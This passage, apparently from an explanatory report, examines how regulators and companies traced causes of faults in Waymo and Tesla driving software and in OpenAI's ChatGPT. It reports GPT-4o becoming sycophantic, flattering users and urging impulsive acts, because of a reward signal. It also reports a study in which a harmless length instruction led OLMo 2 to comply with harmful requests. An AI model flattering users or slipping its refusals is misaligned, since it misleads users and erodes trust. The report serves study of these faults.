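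The reports are weak evidence of how often any of this happens. They come from bystanders and passengers, and none gives a rate. The report of the rolling stop came from a woman who had heard about it from a friend. As the number of cars grows, more people will see one do something strange.

### School buses and a new way of predicting traffic

Waymo gave a much fuller explanation for a fault that affected children. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, all 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses illegally. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district's letter about one car that drove past a bus moments after a student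 crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October, and Waymo filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but consisted of a software update that Waymo had already installed. Waymo had to describe the defect in the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

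Waymo's cars have features to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and it deployed the software widely in mid-September. With the new method, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could calculate that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to get out of the way, even though the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

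This account comes close to describing a mechanism, since it identifies two parts of the software and explains how they combined to produce the behaviour. Neither part had to be dangerous on its own, because the priority features had been there before without causing the problem. But Waymo writes only that the fault occurred "in certain circumstances", so nobody outside the company can tell which buses, streets or car positions the prediction method responded to. Waymo also writes that the software "reasoned that it should proceed", which could describe either a written rule or a learned habit.

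In the filing, Waymo gives a date for the training cause and names the part that changed, but doesn't say whether it changed the data, the objective or the network, or why its tests missed the problem. It left the form's "Description of the cause" box empty.

The timing supports Waymo's account. The first event that the company attributes to the fault came after the August release, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing buses more often and traced the behaviour. But a software release usually changes several things at once, so the strongest test would be to replay one of these encounters with the old prediction method and everything else the same. The account may also not cover every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025)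 reports six incidents since May, and any that happened before the August release had another cause.

Waymo's repair, installed between 5 and 17 November, stops the software from putting clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. The filing also lists other improvements around school buses, but not a correction to the prediction method. If Waymo did not change that method, the software may still wrongly calculate that the car is in a bus's way, but not act on it. The same error could then affect how the car behaves around other priority vehicles, such as public buses.

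### The same behaviour from another cause

After Waymo said it had updated the software, the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, since the installation took 12 days.

That explanation cannot account for a case from January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance,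 the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

From outside, this looks like the fault behind Waymo's earlier recall, but the immediate cause was a person's wrong answer. Replaying the encounter with "Yes" instead of "No" would show whether the car would have stayed where it was. The wrong answer does not explain why the software needed a person's input in clear weather and daylight, or why that input overrode what the car's sensors had registered. The cars that drove past may have lowered the software's confidence. Engineers could test this by removing them from a simulation of the scene.

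In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The behaviour therefore continued, though the repair may have removed one cause and left others. Nobody can compare the violation rates before and after the repair without knowing how many school buses Waymo's cars met in each period. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's plan to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports".

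Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

The Austin district had asked Waymo not to drive when children are usually picked up and dropped off, a remedy that did not depend on the cause. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply.

### When the traffic lights went out

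Remote assistance also played a part when Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes in December 2025, after a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark. Smith considered three possible reasons in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have disrupted the cars' wireless connection, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly.

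Waymo's explanation fits the last of these best. It says its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a person to confirm. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and some replies came late. The cue was therefore a dark signal and an unanswered request. Much of the mechanism lay in the queue, outside the car, so a heat map of the car's network would not have revealed it. Waymo did not explain why its software asks for confirmation at some dark signals but not at others.

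Smith, a legal scholar who writes on automated driving, argues that the company should explain what happened in such incidents and why, and say what it does not yet know.

### An officer out of sight

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned junctions where police officers or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then "temporarily obstructed".

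AutoSpies, a car news site, and TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* give more detail from the filing. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo stopped at the line after an officer signalled it to stop. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

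Waymo had probably described the same crash to NHTSA in May. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) is a copy of a report about a collision in Austin that month, with the exact day removed. According to the report, police officers were directing traffic, and the Waymo stopped and "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection", which an officer had directed the other car to enter. Nobody was hurt, but both cars needed towing. The report does not mention that an officer had told the Waymo to stop, or that the car had lost sight of the officer. A reader would conclude that the car moved because the traffic had cleared.

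The November account provides a plausible cue, the loss of the officer from view, but the mechanism could still take several forms:

- The software may keep an officer's signal only while it can detect the officer.
- It may keep the signal for a fixed time and then discard it.
- It may keep the signal but let an apparently clear junction outweigh it.

Engineers could tell these explanations apart in a simulator. They would first remove the traffic that blocked the view and check that the car stays at the line. Next they would vary how long the traffic blocks the view. If the car always sets off after the same delay, the software is probably discarding the signal on a timer. If it waits until the junction looks clear, the third explanation is more likely. The repair depends on the cause, because a longer timer would not help a car that never stored the signal.

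In this case, as with the pedestrian behind the bus, the car could not see the person. But its lidar was still picking up reflections from the pedestrian's feet, whereas the officer's instruction existed only in what the car had registered earlier. Good detection therefore does not guarantee that the software will retain an instruction.

Waymo completed the update on 6 November, and the reports do not explain what in training had produced the fault. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan suggests that such faults arise because driving is a social activity full of improvised signals that no fixed set of rules covers. He expects Waymo to solve these situations one at a time, "recall by recall". Rare situations are harder to learn from recordings, but this doesn't explain why a car that had already handled the improvised part correctly, by obeying the officer, then stopped obeying.

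### Two explanations for one closed lane

The other November recall concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and it followed an earlier attempt to fix a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, describes cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo, the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone.

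The "and/or" joins two different mechanisms. A car that fails to recognise the zone needs better perception, while a car that recognises it but steers into it to avoid something else needs a better way of weighing one danger against another. Waymo could look for the difference in its logs, where a construction zone in the structured description of the scene would show that the car had recognised it. Again, the company left the box for the cause empty. It changed both parts of the software, made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and began to return them to freeways on 25 June.

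Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The company said none caused a collision. The summer's update may not have addressed the cause of the new incidents, or it may not have been strong enough. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then took its cars off freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

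## Tesla's cars, red lights and the US safety regulator

Unlike Waymo, which owns its robotaxis, Tesla sells its cars mainly to private drivers. Many of the cars have Full Self-Driving (FSD), which, despite its name, is partial automation. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible for obeying traffic law. Tesla has had to account to NHTSA for several faults at junctions. One, in 2022, came from a function that its programmers had written. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating another, in which cars run red lights under a system where a trained network has replaced most of the written code for city driving.

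### A rolling stop that programmers had written

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because a function called "rolling stop" let them pass stop signs without stopping. In its report to NHTSA, Tesla listed the conditions under which the function worked:

- the driver had chosen an FSD profile that allowed it;
- the junction was an all-way stop, where every approaching road has a stop sign;
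- the car was travelling at less than 5.6 mph;
- the software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The list is the cue, and the code that checked it is the mechanism. The cars rolled because Tesla's designers had chosen to include the function in the software they released from October 2020, not because of anything learned in training. After two meetings with NHTSA officials, Tesla switched the function off with a software update.

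Even this fault had a learned component, because the software used trained networks to detect pedestrians and cars. If a network missed a cyclist, the written rule would let the car roll when it should not. But an engineer could have found that error by comparing the record of detected objects with the video.

The next recall, in February 2023, was harder to describe. It covered 362,758 cars whose software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction late in the yellow phase, or stop too briefly at a stop sign. Tesla wrote that this happened in rare circumstances and did not name a function that caused it. FSD at that time combined learned parts with a large amount of hand-written code, so the behaviour probably depended on many parts at once. There was no single function to disable, and Tesla's remedy was an update meant to improve how the car handled these situations.

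### Musk's red light

On 25 August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, broadcast a drive through Palo Alto in a car running an early copy of FSD version 12. He said nobody had programmed the car to recognise things such as roundabouts or speed bumps, and that Tesla had instead trained it on video. About 20 minutes into the drive, the car was waiting at a red light when the arrow for the left-turn lane went green. The car began to drive straight on, and Musk braked. He said Tesla would fix the problem by training the network on more video of traffic lights like these.

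Tesla began releasing version 12 to customers in early 2024. In the release notes, it described a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, that had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets.

Musk's remedy assumes, plausibly, that the network had seen too few examples of a green arrow beside a red light. Suppose the training video contains 100,000 waits at red lights, and in 500 of them an arrow for another lane turns green first. A network that sets off whenever any lamp turns green would match the human driver in 99.5 per cent of these waits. Adding clips in which the driver keeps waiting after the arrow turns green would make this rule less accurate, so training would favour a better rule more strongly. The added clips would have to show this situation. When Codevilla and colleagues trained their simulated cars on more ordinary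 driving, the cars got stuck more often.

But the network may have responded to the cars in the left-turn lane, which start to move when the arrow goes green, rather than to the arrow itself. Engineers could test this by replaying the recording once with the arrow painted out and once with the neighbouring cars removed. Tesla could fix the fault without knowing which cue the network used, because training it on clips of drivers who wait while the next lane moves would correct either mistake. But engineers would need to know the cue to predict where else the car would go wrong. A network that responds to the arrow is dangerous at junctions with separate turning signals, while one that responds to neighbouring cars is also dangerous when a driver in the next lane runs the light.

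Training on video can also bring back a behaviour that Tesla had removed from the code. A network can learn rolling stops from human drivers, which may also have happened at Waymo, unless engineers select the clips or correct the network in some other way. In 2022 Tesla only had to disable one function to stop the behaviour, but with a trained network it has to find and outweigh the examples that teach it, then test whether that worked.

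### Fifty-eight reports and one junction in Maryland

NHTSA opened its investigation on 7 October 2025. The opening summary, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), estimated that 2,882,566 vehicles had the system. The agency had received 58 reports, of which 44 were complaints sent directly to its defects office. The rest were press reports and crash reports that companies must file under a standing order on automated driving. The 58 reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths.

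The two most common types of violation the agency found were entering a junction on red and moving into a lane for oncoming traffic. Eighteen complaints and one press report alleged that a car at a red light had not stayed stopped for the whole red phase, had not stopped fully, or had not detected and displayed the signal correctly. In six crash reports, a car with FSD engaged approached a red light, entered the junction and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries.

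In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car appears to have stopped completely before moving off, as Musk's car did in 2023. This is the reverse of the inertia problem, in which a car fails to set off on green. The stop suggests that the car had responded to the light, or to something that accompanied it, and that a later change set it moving. A car that never slows for a red light needs a different explanation, such as a lamp that the cameras could not see or that the network misread.

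The most useful evidence came from Joppa, Maryland, where several incidents happened at the same junction. After working with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police, the agency concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". If cars repeatedly run a red light at one junction, they are probably responding to a lasting feature of it, such as the position of the signals, the angle of the road or an error in the map. Engineers could drive the same approach many times, cover one signal head or correct the map, and see whether the car stops.

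The agency says Tesla then took action to address the problem at this junction, but does not specify the action in its summary. If Tesla corrected a map entry, the cars would behave better in Joppa but no differently anywhere else the network makes the same mistake. If it retrained the network, the cars might also improve at other junctions, but the retraining might introduce new faults. The repair also makes the junction less useful for finding the cause, unless engineers keep the old software and map to test there.

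The 58 reports are not enough to calculate a failure rate. They include only cases that someone chose or had to report, and a driver who brakes in time may report nothing. The 2.88 million figure counts cars that have FSD, even those whose owners rarely use it. Calculating a rate would require the number of miles driven with FSD engaged or, better, the number of red lights the cars encountered.

### What the agency asked Tesla to explain

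By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four press reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, contains 11 numbered requests to Tesla. The agency asked for the monthly miles driven with FSD engaged, which would let it calculate a rate per mile. It also asked for every potentially relevant complaint, lawsuit and internal report, with the software and map versions in use at the time.

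In the 2022 recall, the defect was a named function. In the letter, the agency instead defined the suspected defect as cars responding to signals, signs or lane markings in a way that may break the law, or not giving the driver an accurate and timely warning. It left Tesla to connect these behaviours to parts of the system.

In its eleventh request, the agency asked Tesla for its assessment of the causal factors, the failure mechanism and the failure mode. Engineers developed these terms for physical parts. If a brake hose leaks because its rubber cracks in the heat, the leak is the failure mode, the cracking is the mechanism, and a bad batch of rubber may be the cause. When a car runs a red light, the failure mode is easy to state, but the mechanism is a computation spread over a very large number of parameters, and the cause may be a shortage of certain video clips among the millions used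 in training. The agency did not ask for the training video, although it defined the system as including the data that contribute to its operation.

For each crash, the agency wanted a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. It was to show what the software had registered about the traffic signals, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, what the car showed the driver, what movement the system planned, and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. Such a record can narrow down the explanation, because different faults leave different traces:

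| Colour the software registered | Movement it planned | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| Green, when the lamp was red | Go | Misread lamp, or a lamp for another lane |
| Red | Go | Planning that responded to something else |
| Red | Stop | Control of the car, or a driver pressing the accelerator |

The timeline would identify the mechanism only roughly. An engineer would still need to find out why the software misread the lamp in the first case, and what the planner had responded to in the second.

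The agency also asked whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash. At a red light this can depend on fractions of a second. Suppose that a car approaches at 20 metres a second, or about 45 mph. If it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it has to start

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 67 \text{ metres}$$

before the line. A driver who notices at that point that the car is not slowing, and who needs 1.5 seconds to react, travels 30 metres before touching the brake. Emergency braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 33 metres, so the car stops about 3 metres short of the line. If the driver waits even a fifth of a second longer to see whether the car will brake, it crosses the line. A driver who trusts the system will often wait that long. This is why the agency asked how much time passed between the first alert and the violation, and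 why it treats a missing warning as part of the suspected defect.

### Outputs that people can read

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in October 2025 that an end-to-end network need not be opaque. He said the network that drives the car can also produce outputs that people can read, such as a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene or a description in words. Engineers can use these outputs to check what the network has detected. Tesla drivers see something similar on the car's screen, which shows nearby vehicles and the colour of traffic lights.

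Critics of this kind of explanation reply that a readable output need not be what determined the action, the same objection that *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* raises to written reasons. The problem is easy to see in a simple design. Suppose that a network turns the camera images $x$ into internal signals $h$, and that two separate parts read those signals:

$$h = E(x), \qquad \text{action} = f(h), \qquad \text{readable output} = g(h)$$

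The part $g$ can report a red light correctly while $f$ relies on signals about the cars in the next lane. Changing the readable output from red to green would not affect the car, because $f$ never receives it. In Motional's planner, by contrast, the path scores come only from the named concepts. Tesla has published too little about its network for outsiders to tell how closely it resembles the simple design with $f$ and $g$. Elluswamy has suggested that the network can use readable outputs as steps in its reasoning. If so, they could influence the action, as the sentences sometimes did in Alpamayo.

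Readable outputs are still useful for finding detection errors. If the network reports green at a red light, engineers have good reason to examine how it interprets lights. The outputs are less useful when the software correctly registers a red light and the car goes anyway, as in the second row of the table, because they cannot show why it went. NHTSA covered this possibility when it asked Tesla to describe any conflicts between what the car indicates to the driver and what it plans to do.

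In some complaints, drivers alleged that the car had displayed the wrong signal state. The cause in each case could be a faulty display, a misread lamp or both. If the screen showed green while the car stopped for the red light, the display would not have shown what the car was responding to. To investigate this, engineers would need to change the lamp in the recording and check whether the display and the planned movement change together.

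### Answers in instalments

Tesla did not immediately comment when the investigation opened, according to Reuters (2025), and it issued an update to FSD that week. The agency gave Tesla until 19 January 2026 to answer its letter, then granted all four of Tesla's requests for more time.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January, granted the first extension and describes how Tesla looked for relevant incidents. Tesla had searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation. Most of the results concerned something else, and 8,313 records still needed reading by hand, which would take 28 days at about 300 a day. After that, Tesla expected to process about ten incidents a week for the detailed questions. Tesla also said it was answering two other large requests from the agency at the same time.

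A word search finds only incidents that somebody described. Tesla could also search the cars' logs for crossings on red, but that search would miss any car whose software had registered a red light as green, because the log would show a lawful crossing. To find those cars, Tesla would need an independent record of the signal, for instance from another trained network or a person watching the video.

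Later extensions moved the answers further into the spring:

| What Tesla had to supply | Date after the extensions |
|---|---|
| Its assessment of causes and failure mechanisms | 23 February 2026 |
| Data and video files for each incident | 9 March 2026 |
| Its tests and software changes | 13 April 2026 |
| Accounts of individual crashes | 17 April 2026 |

Tesla was therefore due to give its overall view of the cause seven weeks before it finished its accounts of the individual crashes. That order makes it harder to base the overall view on the crashes, though Tesla could revise that view later.

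Two details limit what Tesla's answers can show. On 4 March NHTSA extended the deadline for information on tests and software changes, and recorded an agreement that this information would cover only FSD (Supervised), the newer name for the system, although the investigation also includes the older FSD (Beta). A comparison of the two could have shown whether red-light violations became more or less common as Tesla replaced code with a network. On 20 March NHTSA accepted a plan for the crash accounts in which Tesla would first send agreed data. Tesla would write a detailed narrative for incidents without such data, and for certain others only "if deemed necessary". The data can show what the car registered and did, but without a narrative Tesla would not have to explain why.

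The agency's memos give Tesla's reasons for needing more time but none of its explanation of the fault. That explanation may never become public, because a company can ask the agency to keep business information confidential. In a separate investigation into how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version exists. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on that investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

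Tesla's crash reports can be equally uninformative. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* describes two crashes in which a Tesla with driver assistance engaged had stopped in a live freeway lane. Tesla blacked out the narrative and the software version in both reports. Waymo's report on its Austin collision did contain a readable narrative, though it left out the officer's signal to stop.

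La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026), published on 19 October, mentions the review of cars that had allegedly ignored red lights among Tesla's regulatory problems and reports no outcome. The article is mainly about a newer petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The agency has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate the allegation.

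The visibility case suggests how slowly such investigations move. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which the red-light case began, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the next stage, in March 2026. That analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, and Tesla would have to describe the defect in a public report only if it did.

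### What the law requires a company to explain

A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. US federal regulations require the report to describe the defect, the risk, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy. The agency's form also has a box for the cause, which Waymo left empty in two of its recall reports. Tesla could meet these requirements easily in 2022 because the defect was a function with seven conditions. For a trained network, a company can describe the unwanted behaviour and the update that reduces it without identifying the mechanism or what in training caused it.

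NHTSA can demand more during an investigation than the recall rules require. Federal law obliges a company to answer its requests for information, and in its December letter the agency warns Tesla that each failure to do so can cost as much as \$27,874 a day, up to a maximum of \$139,356,994 for a related series of daily violations. The law can force Tesla to hand over its assessment of why the network set off on red, but if Tesla does not know the reason, that assessment will be at best a well-documented guess.

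Many other countries approve a vehicle's systems before it goes on sale, using rules agreed at the United Nations. The UN rules for automated driving, in which the system drives without a supervising driver, are built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For red lights, the main claim might be that the car enters a junction on red less than once in 100,000 red lights. Supporting claims would cover how it detects lamps, matches them to lanes and plans a stop. The evidence would come from tests on roads and in simulators.

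A safety case can succeed without explaining the network. If a car meets $n$ red lights under test conditions and runs none of them, then with 95 per cent confidence its true failure rate in those conditions is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

The car would therefore need to encounter about 300,000 red lights without a violation to support the claim of one violation in 100,000. This test would not require anyone to know how the network recognises a red lamp. But the result would apply only to the tested version, in conditions like those in the test. The test might not include a junction like the one in Joppa, and retraining the network could change the rate. Understanding the mechanism would help the company decide which junctions to test.

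FSD (Supervised) falls under a different set of UN rules, Regulation 171, because a driver supervises it. The Next Web reports that the Dutch regulator approved it under the regulation in April 2026 and, at Tesla's request, withheld its own safety review as a commercial secret. A company can explain its system to a regulator without explaining it to drivers or to independent researchers, who might find errors in the explanation.

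Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations, foreseeable circumstances that create risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. For a car, useful instructions would describe the kinds of junction where it tends to misjudge signals.

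However, Article 13 does not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles that need type approval, the official authorisation to sell a model, mostly to the EU's existing vehicle laws. When the European Commission writes new rules under those laws for AI systems used as safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products were due to begin on 2 August 2027, but the EU has since postponed them to 2 August 2028. For cars, the timing depends instead on when the Commission adopts the new vehicle rules, and the Act sets no deadline for that.

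Even then, the duty would not cover everyone who drives a Tesla. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, but excludes personal, non-professional use. A company with a taxi fleet would be entitled to the instructions, while a private owner, who also has to notice quickly when the car is not slowing for a red light, would have to rely on whatever information vehicle law requires the manufacturer to provide.

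## ChatGPT's flattery and the search for its cause in training

NHTSA had to ask Tesla why its cars ran red lights, and the answer may never become public. OpenAI has published its own investigations of two habits that its chatbot, ChatGPT, acquired in training: flattering users and mentioning goblins. In both, the company looked mainly for what in the training had caused the habit. It had the training data, the rewards and the earlier versions of the model, which outsiders lack.

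### An update that agreed too readily

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

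In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the training in more detail. OpenAI first trains a model to copy good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

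The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy.

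OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but such changes can still cause flattery in combination. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.20 points above a flattering one. A thumbs-up signal that favours the flattering answer by 0.15 would not be enough to put it ahead, and neither would another change that favours it by 0.10. Together, they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, so training makes flattery more likely.

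### Why the trials looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and also assess its chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.

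OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company weighed these impressions against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will flatter them, and their approval will count in its favour in the test.

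### How firmly OpenAI stated the cause

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It was right to be cautious, because restoring the earlier version removed all the changes at once. The answers became more balanced again, which is good evidence that the cause was somewhere in the update but does not show which changes mattered.

To find out, OpenAI could have retrained the model with some of the changes left out. Three changes, each present or absent, give $2^3 = 8$ combinations. The earlier model had none of the changes and the released update had all three, so six more training runs would show the effect of each change alone and of each pair. OpenAI reported no such runs in either account, and it wrote that the update also contained other changes.

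OpenAI also did not identify the kinds of message that set off the flattery or describe the computation inside the network that produced it. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

### The goblins

The second investigation produced more evidence. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. It found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but the habit grew again with GPT-5.4.

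OpenAI then found that the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". From these figures, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere:

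$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

The concentration of goblin mentions suggests that the model was not copying a general internet fashion, which should have spread them more evenly. But it does not by itself show that training caused them, because a model told to be playful might mention goblins anyway.

The researchers therefore looked at the rewards. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had produced during reinforcement learning with its other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked.

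This explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not elsewhere, since OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. The researchers suspected that the habit had spread from Nerdy conversations to others. To test this, they measured how often the model mentioned the creatures at successive points in training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt tripled from 20 to 60 per thousand answers, mentions without it might have tripled from 1 to 3.

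OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training, and the model learned the habit again from its own text. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The researchers found that the model had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but that most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

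The evidence is better than in the flattery case, because the researchers found a specific reward that favoured the behaviour and watched the behaviour spread during training. OpenAI does not report two tests that would have made the diagnosis firmer. The first is to replace "little goblin" with "little fault" in one answer and score both versions, to see whether the reward responded to the creature or to the playful style around it. The second is to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward, keeping everything else the same, because something else in that stage of training could have raised both rates together.

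OpenAI made its fixes too late to test cleanly whether the reward had caused the mentions of creatures. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less once the personality was gone, but this shows the effect of the prompt, not of the reward. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding assistant.

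### Comparing checkpoints and retraining

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. If a behaviour is absent from the checkpoint before a training stage but present in the one after it, something in that stage produced the behaviour. Engineers can then search that stage's data for the cause, remove the data they suspect and train again from the earlier checkpoint.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, carried out all of these steps on OLMo 2, a language model whose developers publish its training data, code and checkpoints. Its last training stage used 378,341 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is marked as accepted and the other as rejected, and training makes the accepted one more likely. Xiao and Aranguri found that after this stage the model complied with harmful requests about 7 per cent of the time if the user added a harmless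 instruction such as "no more than 50 words", which it had almost never done before the stage. It still refused when the extra instruction was missing.

To find the pairs responsible, they used the internal signals of the earlier checkpoint. For a prompt $p$, they fed it the new, compliant answer $r_1$ and the old refusal $r_0$, and subtracted the average signals $\bar a$. They did the same for the accepted and rejected answers, $r_d^+$ and $r_d^-$, in each training pair $d$:

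$$v = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0), \qquad v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^-)$$

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v \cdot v_d}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert v_d \rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the direction in which the model's behaviour changed, averaged over 150 prompts, and $v_d$ is the direction in which the pair pushes the model. A score of 1 means the two point the same way. The method also uncovered mislabelled pairs, in which the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Nobody had planted these pairs. A language model had graded answers from 20 different models, and the highest-graded answer in each case became the accepted one.

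Xiao and Aranguri then changed 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, and repeated the training stage. Removing the highest-ranked pairs cut the harmful compliance by 63 per cent, and swapping their accepted and rejected answers cut it by 78 per cent. The removal is better evidence of what caused the behaviour, because swapping the answers also gives the model thousands of new examples that push it the other way, which might suppress a behaviour whatever its origin. More than a third of the compliance remained after the removal, so the ranking probably missed some of the cause.

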